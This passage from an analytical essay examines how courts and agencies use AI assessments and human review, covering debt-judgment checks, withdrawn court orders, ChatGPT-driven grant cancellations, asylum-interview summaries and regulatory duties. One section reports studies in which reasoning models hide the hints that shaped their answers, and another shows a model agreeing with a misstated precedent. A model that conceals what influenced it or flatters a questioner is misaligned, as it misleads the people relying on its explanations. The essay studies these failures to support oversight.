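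The researchers' best guesses are that the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people very well, and that the type of bail changed the behavior of only about 5 percent of them. The trial shows that advice can change decisions without improving them, but it doesn't prove that human review fails, because even a perfect reviewer would gain little from a weak score. Dyevre (2026) reviewed the wider research in *Man and Machine* and concluded that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

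### Debt cases with quotations attached

The most encouraging experiment on legal work concerns default judgments, which a court enters when the person being sued doesn't respond. California law requires a company that has bought a debt to document it, and court staff are supposed to check the documents. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 100 cases in which one California court had granted judgment. Four had defects serious enough to rule out any judgment, four more claimed too much money, and 37 needed corrections before judgment. Court review without AI had missed these problems, so it is not a very high standard for AI-assisted review to beat.

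The researchers built a GPT-4.1 assistant that checked seven requirements, such as whether the company had sued in time. It first picked out relevant passages, and ordinary software confirmed that each one appeared in the case file. After that check, the model wrote its recommendation, with links to the quoted pages.

Sixty-six law students then reviewed 12 cases each, with or without the assistant. The assistant raised their average accuracy from about 88 to 93 percent and cut the time they spent on each requirement by a quarter. On the requirement about the date of the last payment, the students scored 78 percent alone and 88 percent with the assistant. The assistant alone scored 86 percent, so some students must have caught its mistakes.

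The quotations probably helped, because a student could open the page and check whether the date was there. The caseworkers in Los Angeles had no links to source pages. But the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure that this explains their different results.

Quotations are less useful for finding what a model has overlooked. In 24 of the reviews, the documents did not support the debtor's address. Students working alone noticed 18 of these defects, and students with the assistant noticed 16. That difference could easily be chance. For another kind of defect, the assistant raised the share caught from 58 to 95 percent. A court should still count missed defects separately, since a gain in average accuracy could hide them.

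### Popular tools and faster courts

Officials may like a tool that doesn't improve their work. In Colorado, researchers gave unemployment officials a language model that drafted follow-up questions for workers and employers. According to *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, the officials rated it highly, and their questions were much better than those in the agency's old files. But officials who worked without the model in the same experiment did just as well and just as quickly. Without that control group, the agency would have credited the model with the whole improvement. (The model may have made different officials' work more alike, which would be a real benefit.)

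A much larger trial in Pakistan had better results, although it did not test whether judges catch errors. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. The first group received JudgeGPT, a chatbot that could search Pakistani statutes and court decisions, and training in how to use it. The second received the chatbot but only a general course on technology and law, and the third took only the general course.

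The specific training made judges use the chatbot about four times as much. It also shifted their use from open-ended legal questions, where mistakes are harder to spot, to tasks such as improving a draft. Districts with a typical number of these trained judges resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3 percent, and appeals fell slightly.

The appeal rate is a weak measure of accuracy, because someone who lost unfairly may not know it or may not be able to afford an appeal. A direct test would have been to give the judges answers with known mistakes and count how many they corrected. The training is probably still worth copying, since a judge has less need to catch errors if she uses the tool mainly where errors are easy to see.

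### Why questioning the model is not cross-examination

A lawyer who doubts a doctor's opinion can ask the doctor under oath how she reached it. She has some memory of her reasoning, and she risks her reputation and a perjury charge if she lies. If the lawyer asks a language model why it called an injury old, the model generates more text, which may not describe what produced the answer.

Researchers add a hint to a question, such as a note that favors one answer, and check whether a model that follows the hint acknowledges it. *Lie to Me* (2026) applied this test to models that reason at length before answering. Their preliminary reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 percent of cases, but their answers did so in only about 28.6 percent. These figures are approximate because they come from a keyword search, and two other scoring methods differed by 13 percentage points. The models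 acknowledged hints that involved social pressure, such as somebody else's opinion, less often than hints that involved breaking a rule.

An insurer's letter in a medical file could work like such a hint. If the letter says the injury is old, the model may reach that conclusion because of the letter but cite only the scans in its explanation. The preliminary reasoning might reveal the letter's influence, but companies often show users only a summary of that reasoning. A court should ask for as much of it as the company will provide, without treating it as a complete account.

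Leading questions are a further problem. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, had a model play a government lawyer answering judges' questions in a case about TikTok. When one question misstated an earlier Supreme Court decision, the model accepted the mistake and reasoned from it. A human expert who did that on the stand would show the jury something about how well she knew her subject. A model's concession may show only that it tends to agree with the questioner, and the other side could probably then get it to concede the opposite.

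Rerunning the model without a key document is a better way to test whether the document affected the conclusion than asking the model questions. If the conclusion consistently changes when a worker's lawyer removes the insurer's letter, the letter mattered, whatever reasons the model gave.

### Two withdrawn court orders

In 2025, two federal judges issued orders containing errors that almost any careful reader could have found. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programs in public schools, and Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey ruled in a securities case involving the company CorMedix. The errors included misquoted state law, references to people who had nothing to do with the case, and invented quotations from defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

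Judge Wingate's law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Judge Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission. FedScoop reported that the intern also told nobody and broke the chambers' policy. Neither order had gone through the judge's usual review before release, according to Reuters (2025), and both judges have since changed their procedures.

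These episodes show that a rule requiring review does not guarantee that anyone will do it. The intern used AI despite Neals's policy, and the parties could not tell from the judge's signature how the order had been written. Because the normal checks never took place, the episodes don't show that judges overlook AI errors when they read a draft carefully.

The judges withdrew the orders after litigants pointed out the errors (ABA Journal, *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*). This is good evidence for relying on an opponent to catch errors, since she has a strong motive to look and knows what she really said. But many cases have no active opponent. In California debt collection cases, fewer than 9 percent of defendants respond, according to research that Worledge and colleagues cite. An invented quotation is also much easier to prove wrong than a bad judgment about whether an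 injury is old.

AI use in chambers is now common enough that it matters whether human review catches the errors. In a 2026 survey of 112 federal judges, described by Ho and Martin, more than 60 percent had used at least one AI tool in their work, and nearly a quarter had no official policy on AI use.

### What reviewers need

Reviewers need enough time. Worledge and colleagues' research assistants took an average of 14 minutes to check a debt case with about 55 pages of documents, while court staff may have as little as four. In four minutes, an official can read the model's summary or some of the file, but not both properly. An agency that adopts a model and then doubles each official's caseload removes much of the review that was supposed to make the model safe.

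Reviewers need the original documents and a record of what the model did with them. Ho and Martin asked Claude Fable 5 to analyze public comments on a change to federal environmental rules. In 18 minutes, it searched a collection of 88,800 comments and wrote a useful memo with citations. They had to inspect its individual steps to discover that it had retrieved only the top ten results of each search. Every quotation in such a memo could be accurate even if the model had missed the most important objection.

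Officials must also be free to disagree with the model. If they have to write a page of reasons to reject its answer but can accept it with one click, many will accept it when they are unsure. An agency could require a short reason for either choice, and it shouldn't judge officials by how often they agree with the model.

Reviewers should know where the model tends to go wrong. For example, an official who knows that the model often refuses claims from people paid in cash can check how the claimant is paid. Learning the correct answer after each case also helps people judge both their own accuracy and the AI's, according to research summarized in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025). But most officials seldom find out which of their unappealed decisions were wrong.

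### Measuring the review

An agency can test its reviewers by adding files with known answers to their normal work. Some of the assessments in these files should be right and others wrong. The experiment in *Think Before You Accept* (2026) tested students this way, with four sound and four flawed AI suggestions about their research proposals. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score and varied whether the score was labelled as a person's or an AI's. An agency could vary the label in the same way to see whether its staff check a colleague's work more carefully than a model's. It would have to keep test decisions from reaching real claimants.

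Two rates matter. The catch rate *c* is the share of wrong assessments that reviewers correct, and the false override rate *o* is the share of right ones that they change to wrong ones. If the model is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the error rate after review is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong. Officials correct 40 of those errors but also change 27 of the 900 right answers to wrong ones, a false override rate of 3 percent. The review helps slightly, reducing the total from 100 errors to 87 (60 uncorrected and 27 new). The officials' 67 changes overstate the benefit of the review because 27 of them were mistakes.

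If a better model is wrong in only 20 of 1,000 claims and the officials' two rates stay the same, they correct eight errors and add about 29, so the total rises from 20 to about 41. Review that reduced errors with a mediocre model can therefore increase them with a good one. Review may still be worth keeping, because wrongly refusing a benefit may be much worse than wrongly granting one, and officials may catch the worst errors. But the agency should measure the two rates again whenever it changes the model.

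It might also change the order of the work. An official who sees the model's answer first is in much the same position as the firearms examiner who checked a match already knowing her colleague's conclusion. Instead, the official and the model could each decide separately, with a second official settling any disagreement. If officials are wrong 12 percent of the time, the model is wrong 10 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on a yes-or-no question in 1.2 percent of cases. They will disagree in 19.6 percent, and the second official will get 12 percent of those wrong:

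0.012 + 0.196 × 0.12 ≈ 0.036

The overall error rate would be about 3.6 percent, and roughly one case in five would need a second human decision. In practice, officials and the model tend to make mistakes on the same cases, so the true rate would be higher. The agency would also save less time than if officials just approved the model's answers.

A court can ask for the same evidence when a party relies on human review. If the insurer argues that a doctor approved every conclusion, the judge can ask how long the doctor spent on each file, whether she saw the scans or only the model's summary, and how often she disagreed with the model. The most useful figure would be how many known errors she caught in a test. If she has never taken such a test, her approval adds little unless she can explain from the file itself why this worker's injury is old.

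## How reliable an agency's AI assessment must be

If the worker with the back injury applies to the Social Security Administration for disability benefits, an official decides his claim instead of a court. The official could have a language model read his medical file, and Rule 702 would not apply to the result. The federal evidence rules cover proceedings in federal courts, and the Social Security Act expressly lets the agency receive evidence that a court would exclude. Whether this is sensible depends on the worker's other protections.

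### Substantial evidence

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 governs how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them. In a formal hearing, an agency may receive almost any evidence, but its decision must rest on "reliable, probative, and substantial evidence." Courts have concentrated on "substantial" evidence, meaning evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate, rather than on the word "reliable," which could be read to require proof that a model works. The agency official normally has to decide which facts are more likely than not to be true. A reviewing court asks only whether a reasonable official could have reached the same conclusion, so it may uphold a finding that it thinks is probably wrong.

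*Richardson v. Perales* (1971) also concerned a back injury. Pedro Perales, a truck driver, said he had been hurt at work and could no longer do his job. The agency rejected his claim, relying on written reports by doctors who did not attend the hearing. The Supreme Court held that the reports could be substantial evidence even though they were hearsay. The doctors had examined Perales themselves, had no stake in the result, and largely agreed with one another. Perales could have subpoenaed them but had not asked to. The Court added that bringing doctors to more than 20,000 disability hearings a year would be very expensive.

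A language model's reading of the file has few of the advantages of the doctors' reports in *Perales*. The model has not examined anyone, and nobody can subpoena it. Five matching answers from language models are weaker support than five doctors' reports, because models tend to make the same mistakes. So although *Perales* is good authority for relying on doctors' reports, it is much weaker authority for relying on a model's summary of them.

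*Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019) is more helpful to an agency whose vendor withholds information. When Biestek sought disability benefits, an expert testified about how many jobs he could still do. She relied partly on her own surveys of employers, which she refused to hand over because they were confidential. The Supreme Court held, 6–3, that her refusal did not automatically prevent her testimony from being substantial evidence. Judges must consider each case separately and may count a refusal against the expert. By the same reasoning, a vendor's refusal to release its test results might not automatically disqualify an AI assessment, though Biestek's lawyer could at least question the expert about her methods.

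Some courts have asked more of agencies. In *Niam v. Ashcroft* (2004), an asylum case, a federal appeals court in Chicago accepted that *Daubert* does not strictly bind agencies but thought they were still bound by its spirit. An agency in that court's jurisdiction would have trouble defending an untested model, though other courts are free to disagree.

Many agency decisions, including most decisions about grants, involve no formal hearing. Courts then ask whether the decision was arbitrary or capricious. Under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the agency must have examined the relevant data and given a satisfactory explanation for its decision. This could become a test of reliability, because citing a model's output explains very little unless the agency also had a reason to trust the model. But a court normally reviews the record the agency compiles, and the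 agency may leave the model out of it.

### Volume, appeals and scale

Agencies have good reasons to avoid courtroom procedure. If an agency held a *Daubert* hearing for each of 100,000 claims, hardly anyone would get paid on time, and a year without benefits can harm a claimant as much as a wrong refusal. Courts also screen expert evidence largely to protect jurors, who may encounter a method once in their lives. An official who reads medical files every day may notice more of the method's faults. And a claimant who loses can usually appeal.

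These are better arguments against repeated hearings than against testing. An agency can test one version of a model once and use the results in every claim of that kind, so the testing time per claim falls as the number of claims rises. The test of 300 files described earlier would take officials 1,200 hours, or about 43 seconds per claim across 100,000 claims.

Appeals help only the people who use them. Suppose an agency using a model wrongly refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of those claimants appeal, and 90 win. The other 910 get nothing. Many claimants have no lawyer and don't know that the agency used a model. In a lawsuit between a worker and an insurer, a judge decides between them, but an agency chooses the model, writes the prompt and decides whether to believe the answer.

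Errors can also spread through an entire program before anyone stops them, as happened with two older systems that did not use language models. In 2013, Michigan introduced software called MiDAS that accused people of unemployment fraud when records didn't match, often because they had not answered a questionnaire. The state later reviewed its findings and determined that about 85 percent of the roughly 40,000 fully automatic ones were wrong. The error rate was much lower, but still 44 percent, among the roughly 22,600 findings in which a person had played some part.

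Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used a simple calculation that anyone could have checked. It took a person's annual income from tax records and assumed she had earned it evenly over the year. Suppose she earned A$2,000 in each of 13 two-week periods, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the next 13. The averaging put A$1,000 of income into every period, so she appeared to owe money for the half of the year when she earned nothing. A federal judge later found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

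Robodebt also shows the risk of relying on appeals. Tribunal members ruled against the averaging method in individual cases from 2017, but the department did not appeal those rulings and kept using the method on everyone else. An explanation would not have been enough either, since the calculation was easy to explain. Comparing a few hundred calculated debts with actual payslips would have exposed the problem.

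### Raising the standard with the stakes

American constitutional law already has a way to match safeguards to the harm an error would do. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), George Eldridge argued that the government owed him a hearing before it stopped his disability benefits. The Supreme Court weighed three things:

- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk of a wrongful loss under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it
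- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

Eldridge lost. The Court thought that disability decisions usually rested on routine medical reports of the kind it had trusted in *Perales*, and that a hearing after the benefits stopped was enough. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure in the meantime.

The second factor requires something close to an error rate, and the Court had very poor data for estimating one. Depending on the calculation, reversal rates ranged from 3.3 percent of all decisions to 58.6 percent of those that claimants had appealed at a certain stage. The first figure excludes mistakes that nobody appealed, and the second comes from an unusual group of cases. An agency that uses a language model can get better data by running the model on files with known answers.

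A simplified version of the calculation shows why this matters. Suppose an extra safeguard costs *c* per case and prevents a wrongful refusal in a share *r* of cases, and each wrongful refusal does harm *H*. The safeguard is worth its cost if

r × H > c

If a second official's reading costs $60 per file and prevents a wrongful refusal in 2 percent of cases, it is worth doing when a wrongful refusal costs the claimant more than $3,000. That would justify it for disability benefits of $1,500 a month that take a year to restore, but not for a disputed $300 payment. If a better model means the second reading prevents a wrongful refusal in only 0.2 percent of cases, the break-even point rises to $30,000. A more accurate model can therefore justify a lighter check, but only if the agency has measured how often the second reading prevents a wrongful refusal.

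It is hard to put a price on returning someone to a country where she may be killed. For an asylum claim, even a tiny *r* can justify an expensive safeguard. An agency could reasonably adjust its requirements along these lines:

| Use of the model | Harm if it is wrong | Evidence and safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting which office should handle a letter | A short delay | Occasional checks |
| Flagging a possible overpayment | Stress, and perhaps a wrongful debt | Measured rate of false accusations, and an official's check before any demand for money |
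| Recommending an end to disability benefits | Months without income | Both error rates on recent files, with results for important groups, and an independent reading before payments stop |
| Summarizing an asylum interview | Possibly irreversible | Rates of omissions and inventions, and a check of every summary against the transcript |

*Mathews* does not require any of this. Courts use it to decide which procedures are due, such as notice or a hearing, and have not used it to set a maximum error rate. It also applies only to people with a protected interest in liberty or property. Someone who already receives disability benefits has such an interest, but a scholar applying for her first grant usually doesn't. The three factors are still a sensible guide for an agency or legislature setting its own standard.

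### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In early April 2025, US officials canceled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), worth over $100 million. Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) writes in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that the selection began with NEH staff rating existing grants for their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding. For example, staff rated a book about Black and Indigenous farmers "high" because it discussed racial discrimination and the taking of land, according to the American Historical Association's *Statement of undisputed material facts* (2026), filed by the grantees' side.

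Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh then arrived from DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office. Neither had experience with grants or with judging humanities scholarship. Fox submitted short descriptions of the grants that staff had marked as unrelated to DEI to ChatGPT, one at a time, with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer factually in under 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No" followed by a brief explanation. In the version of the prompt that Fortune (2026) printed from the court exhibit, he also told ChatGPT not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description."

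Fox did not define DEI, and he admitted he wasn't sure how ChatGPT understood it. He and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum's new pavilion, an edition of ancient Roman laws, and the preservation of old Boston Pops concert recordings. It connected the museum to DEI because the exhibit would be "inclusive." Fox put the answers in a "DEI Rationale" column in the spreadsheets he used to select grants for cancellation.

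This prompt could not have had a meaningful error rate, because nobody had decided what a correct answer was. The words "at all" also set a very low bar, since almost any project about people can relate to diversity somehow. That wording alone could explain most of the strange answers, although it is possible, as McMahon suspected, that ChatGPT had inferred that its users wanted reasons to cancel grants. Fox could have tested the effect of the wording by asking instead whether promoting DEI was each project's main purpose, since rewording a question often changes a model's answer. He could also have included some grants that everyone agreed were unrelated to DEI and counted how many ChatGPT flagged.

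Human review did not help much. The government could not name a grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale. NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, noticed that some rationales showed no connection to DEI, and on April 1 he asked DOGE to let those projects continue. Fox and Cavanaugh refused. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales. DOGE wrote the cancellation letters and sent them under his name. The letters referred to the agency's priorities but did not mention AI.

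In May 2026, McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unlawful because they discriminated by viewpoint in violation of the First Amendment, violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and were made by DOGE without legal authority. The government had argued that any classification by viewpoint resulted from ChatGPT, not from the government. She rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. She ordered the government to rescind the cancellations, but not to pay the grants immediately. According to ACLS, one of the plaintiffs, the government appealed on July 6 but must comply with the ruling in the meantime.

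This case involved an unreliable method, but the ruling does not establish how reliable an agency's method must be. McMahon did not decide whether the cancellations were arbitrary and capricious, the claim under which a court would normally ask whether an agency's method made sense. She also wrote that whether ChatGPT had labeled a grant correctly did not matter for the constitutional claims. Even a model that identified DEI projects perfectly would have led to the same violation.

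The earlier dispute over the record may matter more for future cases. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which showed that anyone had used AI. McMahon found the record incomplete and ordered the government to add to it. About 3,700 more documents and sworn testimony followed, and only then could the court see the prompt. These grantees had the support of national organizations and experienced lawyers. A person who loses a modest benefit is unlikely to be able to force that disclosure, so an agency should have to include the prompt, the model version and the answer in the record from the start.

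### Summaries of asylum interviews

The UK Home Office was far more careful. It built a tool that uses a language model to summarize asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, and tested it in two eight-week pilots in 2024. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compares 334 cases in which officials had a summary with 95 in which they did not. Officials with a summary reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32 percent, which implies a drop from about 72 minutes to 49.

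Technical specialists checked every summary before the officials saw it and removed 9 percent for being inaccurate or incomplete. If the 334 logged cases are the 91 percent that remained, the specialists rejected about 33 of 367 summaries, so the true rate is probably between 6 and 12 percent. Foxglove, which campaigns against harmful uses of technology, objected to the Home Office calling this a "small proportion." It noted that 90,686 asylum cases were awaiting a first decision at the end of 2024. At the pilot's rate, about 8,200 of them would get a defective summary.

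The 9 percent figure does not measure how many asylum decisions would be wrong, since a summary might misstate a date that makes no difference, or an official might notice the mistake in the transcript. The figure also combines invented or distorted facts with missing ones, which are harder to catch. An official can look up a date that seems suspicious, but nothing in the summary would prompt her to look for an arrest it left out. The evaluation would have been more useful if it had reported the two kinds of error separately, along with how many of the errors could have affected the claim.

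The Home Office also concluded, from a sample its quality reviewers checked, that the tool did not affect the quality of decisions. That result covers only officials who received summaries that had passed the specialists' check, so it doesn't show what they would do with the other 9 percent. The pilot was also small. Even if reviewers had checked all 429 logged cases and found about 90 percent of the decisions sound, they could easily have missed a fall of five percentage points.

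The time saving has a similar problem, because it counts only the officials' time. If a specialist needs more than 23 minutes to compare a summary with a long transcript, checking every summary takes more time than the tool saves. If the Home Office drops the check, officials save the 23 minutes but receive the bad summaries. References to the transcript might partly solve this, since an official could then verify each statement quickly. The designers left them out of the pilot to keep the tool simple, and some officials said this limited how much time they saved.

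Officials had mixed feelings about the summaries. Only 26 of the 60 in the first pilot answered the survey. About 77 percent of those said a summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42 percent thought it contained the right amount of information, and 23 percent (about six people) were not fully confident in it. Nobody interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. Their assurance is weak evidence, like the trial judge's in *Loomis*, and it is hard to see how a summary could save a third of the reading time without affecting what an official reads closely.

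The department's main defense is that the tool only assists. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, Alex Norris (2026) stressed that officials cannot use it to decide a claim. In another answer, included in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, a minister repeated the 9 percent figure and said that the department was not yet using the tool operationally. But lawyers whose opinion EIN reported argue that the tool creates "new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" instead of just organizing the original, and that this could allow applicants to challenge decisions.

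The lawyers seem right about the evidence, whatever a court decides about the law, because an official who starts with a summary learns from the model what the case is about. But the defense has some merit, because an official who must read the transcript can catch errors that a fully automatic system would carry into its decision.

Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns that summarizing interviews with people whose first language is not English creates further risks of inaccuracy. The Home Office compared decisions for the most common nationality and found no significant difference, but it acknowledged that the pilot was too small to test every group. Applicants know what they said and could help find mistakes, but according to SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, the Home Office doesn't tell them when it uses the tools. Giving each applicant the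 summary and a chance to correct it would be a small burden compared with the harm of a wrongful refusal, although many would need an interpreter or a lawyer to check it properly. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) goes further and calls for an independent investigation and remedies for applicants whom the tools have affected.

The pilot tool used a model based on GPT-4, according to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes, but the Home Office should measure the error rate again before using one. The specialists' checks in 2024 show that it knows how to do this.

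### What agencies must do before they use AI

Courts usually see an agency's AI assessment after it has affected someone. Several governments also set duties that apply earlier, and these vary widely in how much an agency must know about a system's errors.

**United States.** The White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 on April 3, 2025, the day after DOGE carried out most of the grant cancellations. It replaced a 2024 memo that also required testing. M-25-21 covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights or access to government services. Agencies must test such systems before use in a way that reflects expected real-world results, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who use them, and offer affected people human review and a chance to appeal. An agency that can't inspect a vendor's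 model can test it by submitting queries and examining the answers.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to adopt these practices for high-impact systems or stop using the systems, but their chief AI officers can grant waivers, and some pilots are exempt. The memo sets no maximum error rate and does not expressly require agencies to measure one, although a serious test of a yes-or-no system would probably have to. An agency might also argue that a summary is never the "principal basis" for a decision. A claimant generally can't sue an agency for ignoring a budget office memo.

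Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in 2019 and covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them, so a summary tool is less likely to fall outside it. Before using a system, a department must complete a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four impact levels, from Level I for decisions with brief, reversible effects to Level IV for decisions with very serious, irreversible ones. The requirements become stricter at higher levels, much as they would under the *Mathews* factors. Outside experts must review systems from Level II up, and a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

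Canada revised the directive in June 2025 and gave existing systems until June 24, 2026 to meet the new requirements. Departments must test for bias and other problems that could make results unfair, check the quality of their data, and monitor outcomes. They do not have to report a measured error rate or keep it below a set limit. This is a weakness at Levels III and IV, where the directive relies heavily on a human decision-maker but does not require anyone to measure how many errors that person catches.

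**European Union.** The EU's AI Act classifies many systems as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide eligibility for essential benefits or to help examine asylum applications. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the developer must state in the instructions what that level is and which metrics it used. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, which includes staying aware of automation bias. These duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as benefits and asylum. Systems that public authorities are already using when the duties begin must comply by August 2, 2030.

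The AI Act comes closest to requiring an error rate, since a developer can't honestly state an accuracy level without measuring it. But the Act sets no minimum accuracy, and a system with high overall accuracy can still have a high rate of wrongful refusals. The developer may also test the system on files quite unlike the agency's own. The Act exempts some systems that only perform a preparatory task, and an agency might claim that summarizing is such a task. Exempting summaries of asylum interviews would be a bad result, because the facts in the summary may determine the rest of the decision.

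### The right to an explanation

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a lender refused a woman a loan after a German credit agency had calculated her score. The agency argued that the lender had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

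The same reasoning could apply when an official signs whatever a model recommends. An agency would then find it harder to argue that the model only assists, and evidence of how often officials disagree with it would matter. The reasoning applies less clearly to a summary than to a score, because a summary doesn't recommend a result. The Court also referred to the GDPR's safeguards, which include suitable statistical methods and steps to reduce the risk of errors. These safeguards require care about accuracy, but they don't explicitly require anyone to measure or disclose an error rate.

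In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had applied to her data. Telling her how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not. If the explanation involved trade secrets, the company would have to give them to a court or regulator, which would decide how much she could see.

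An agency could explain a language model's conclusion by rerunning the model with a document removed or a date corrected, and telling the applicant whether the conclusion changes. She may then learn that the refusal depended on a bad translation. But she still won't know whether the model is usually right about claims like hers, and a clear explanation doesn't improve a bad method, such as Robodebt's.

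| Rule | Current timing | Does it demand a measured error rate? |
|---|---|---|
| US memo M-25-21 | Agencies had until April 3, 2026 | Not expressly, though it requires testing before use |
| Canadian directive | In effect, with a June 24, 2026 deadline for older systems | No, though it requires tests for bias and outside review at higher levels |
| EU AI Act, benefits and asylum | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2030 for older public systems | In effect yes, through stated accuracy levels, but with no fixed maximum |
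| GDPR, *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Already applies | No |

A short clause in any of these rules could fill the gap by requiring agencies to publish the rates of both kinds of error for the version in use, along with the number and type of files tested. An agency that can't name a correct answer, as with the question about DEI, would have to say so before using the model. The requirement would be realistic, since the Home Office published a rough version of such a figure after a pilot with fewer than 100 officials.
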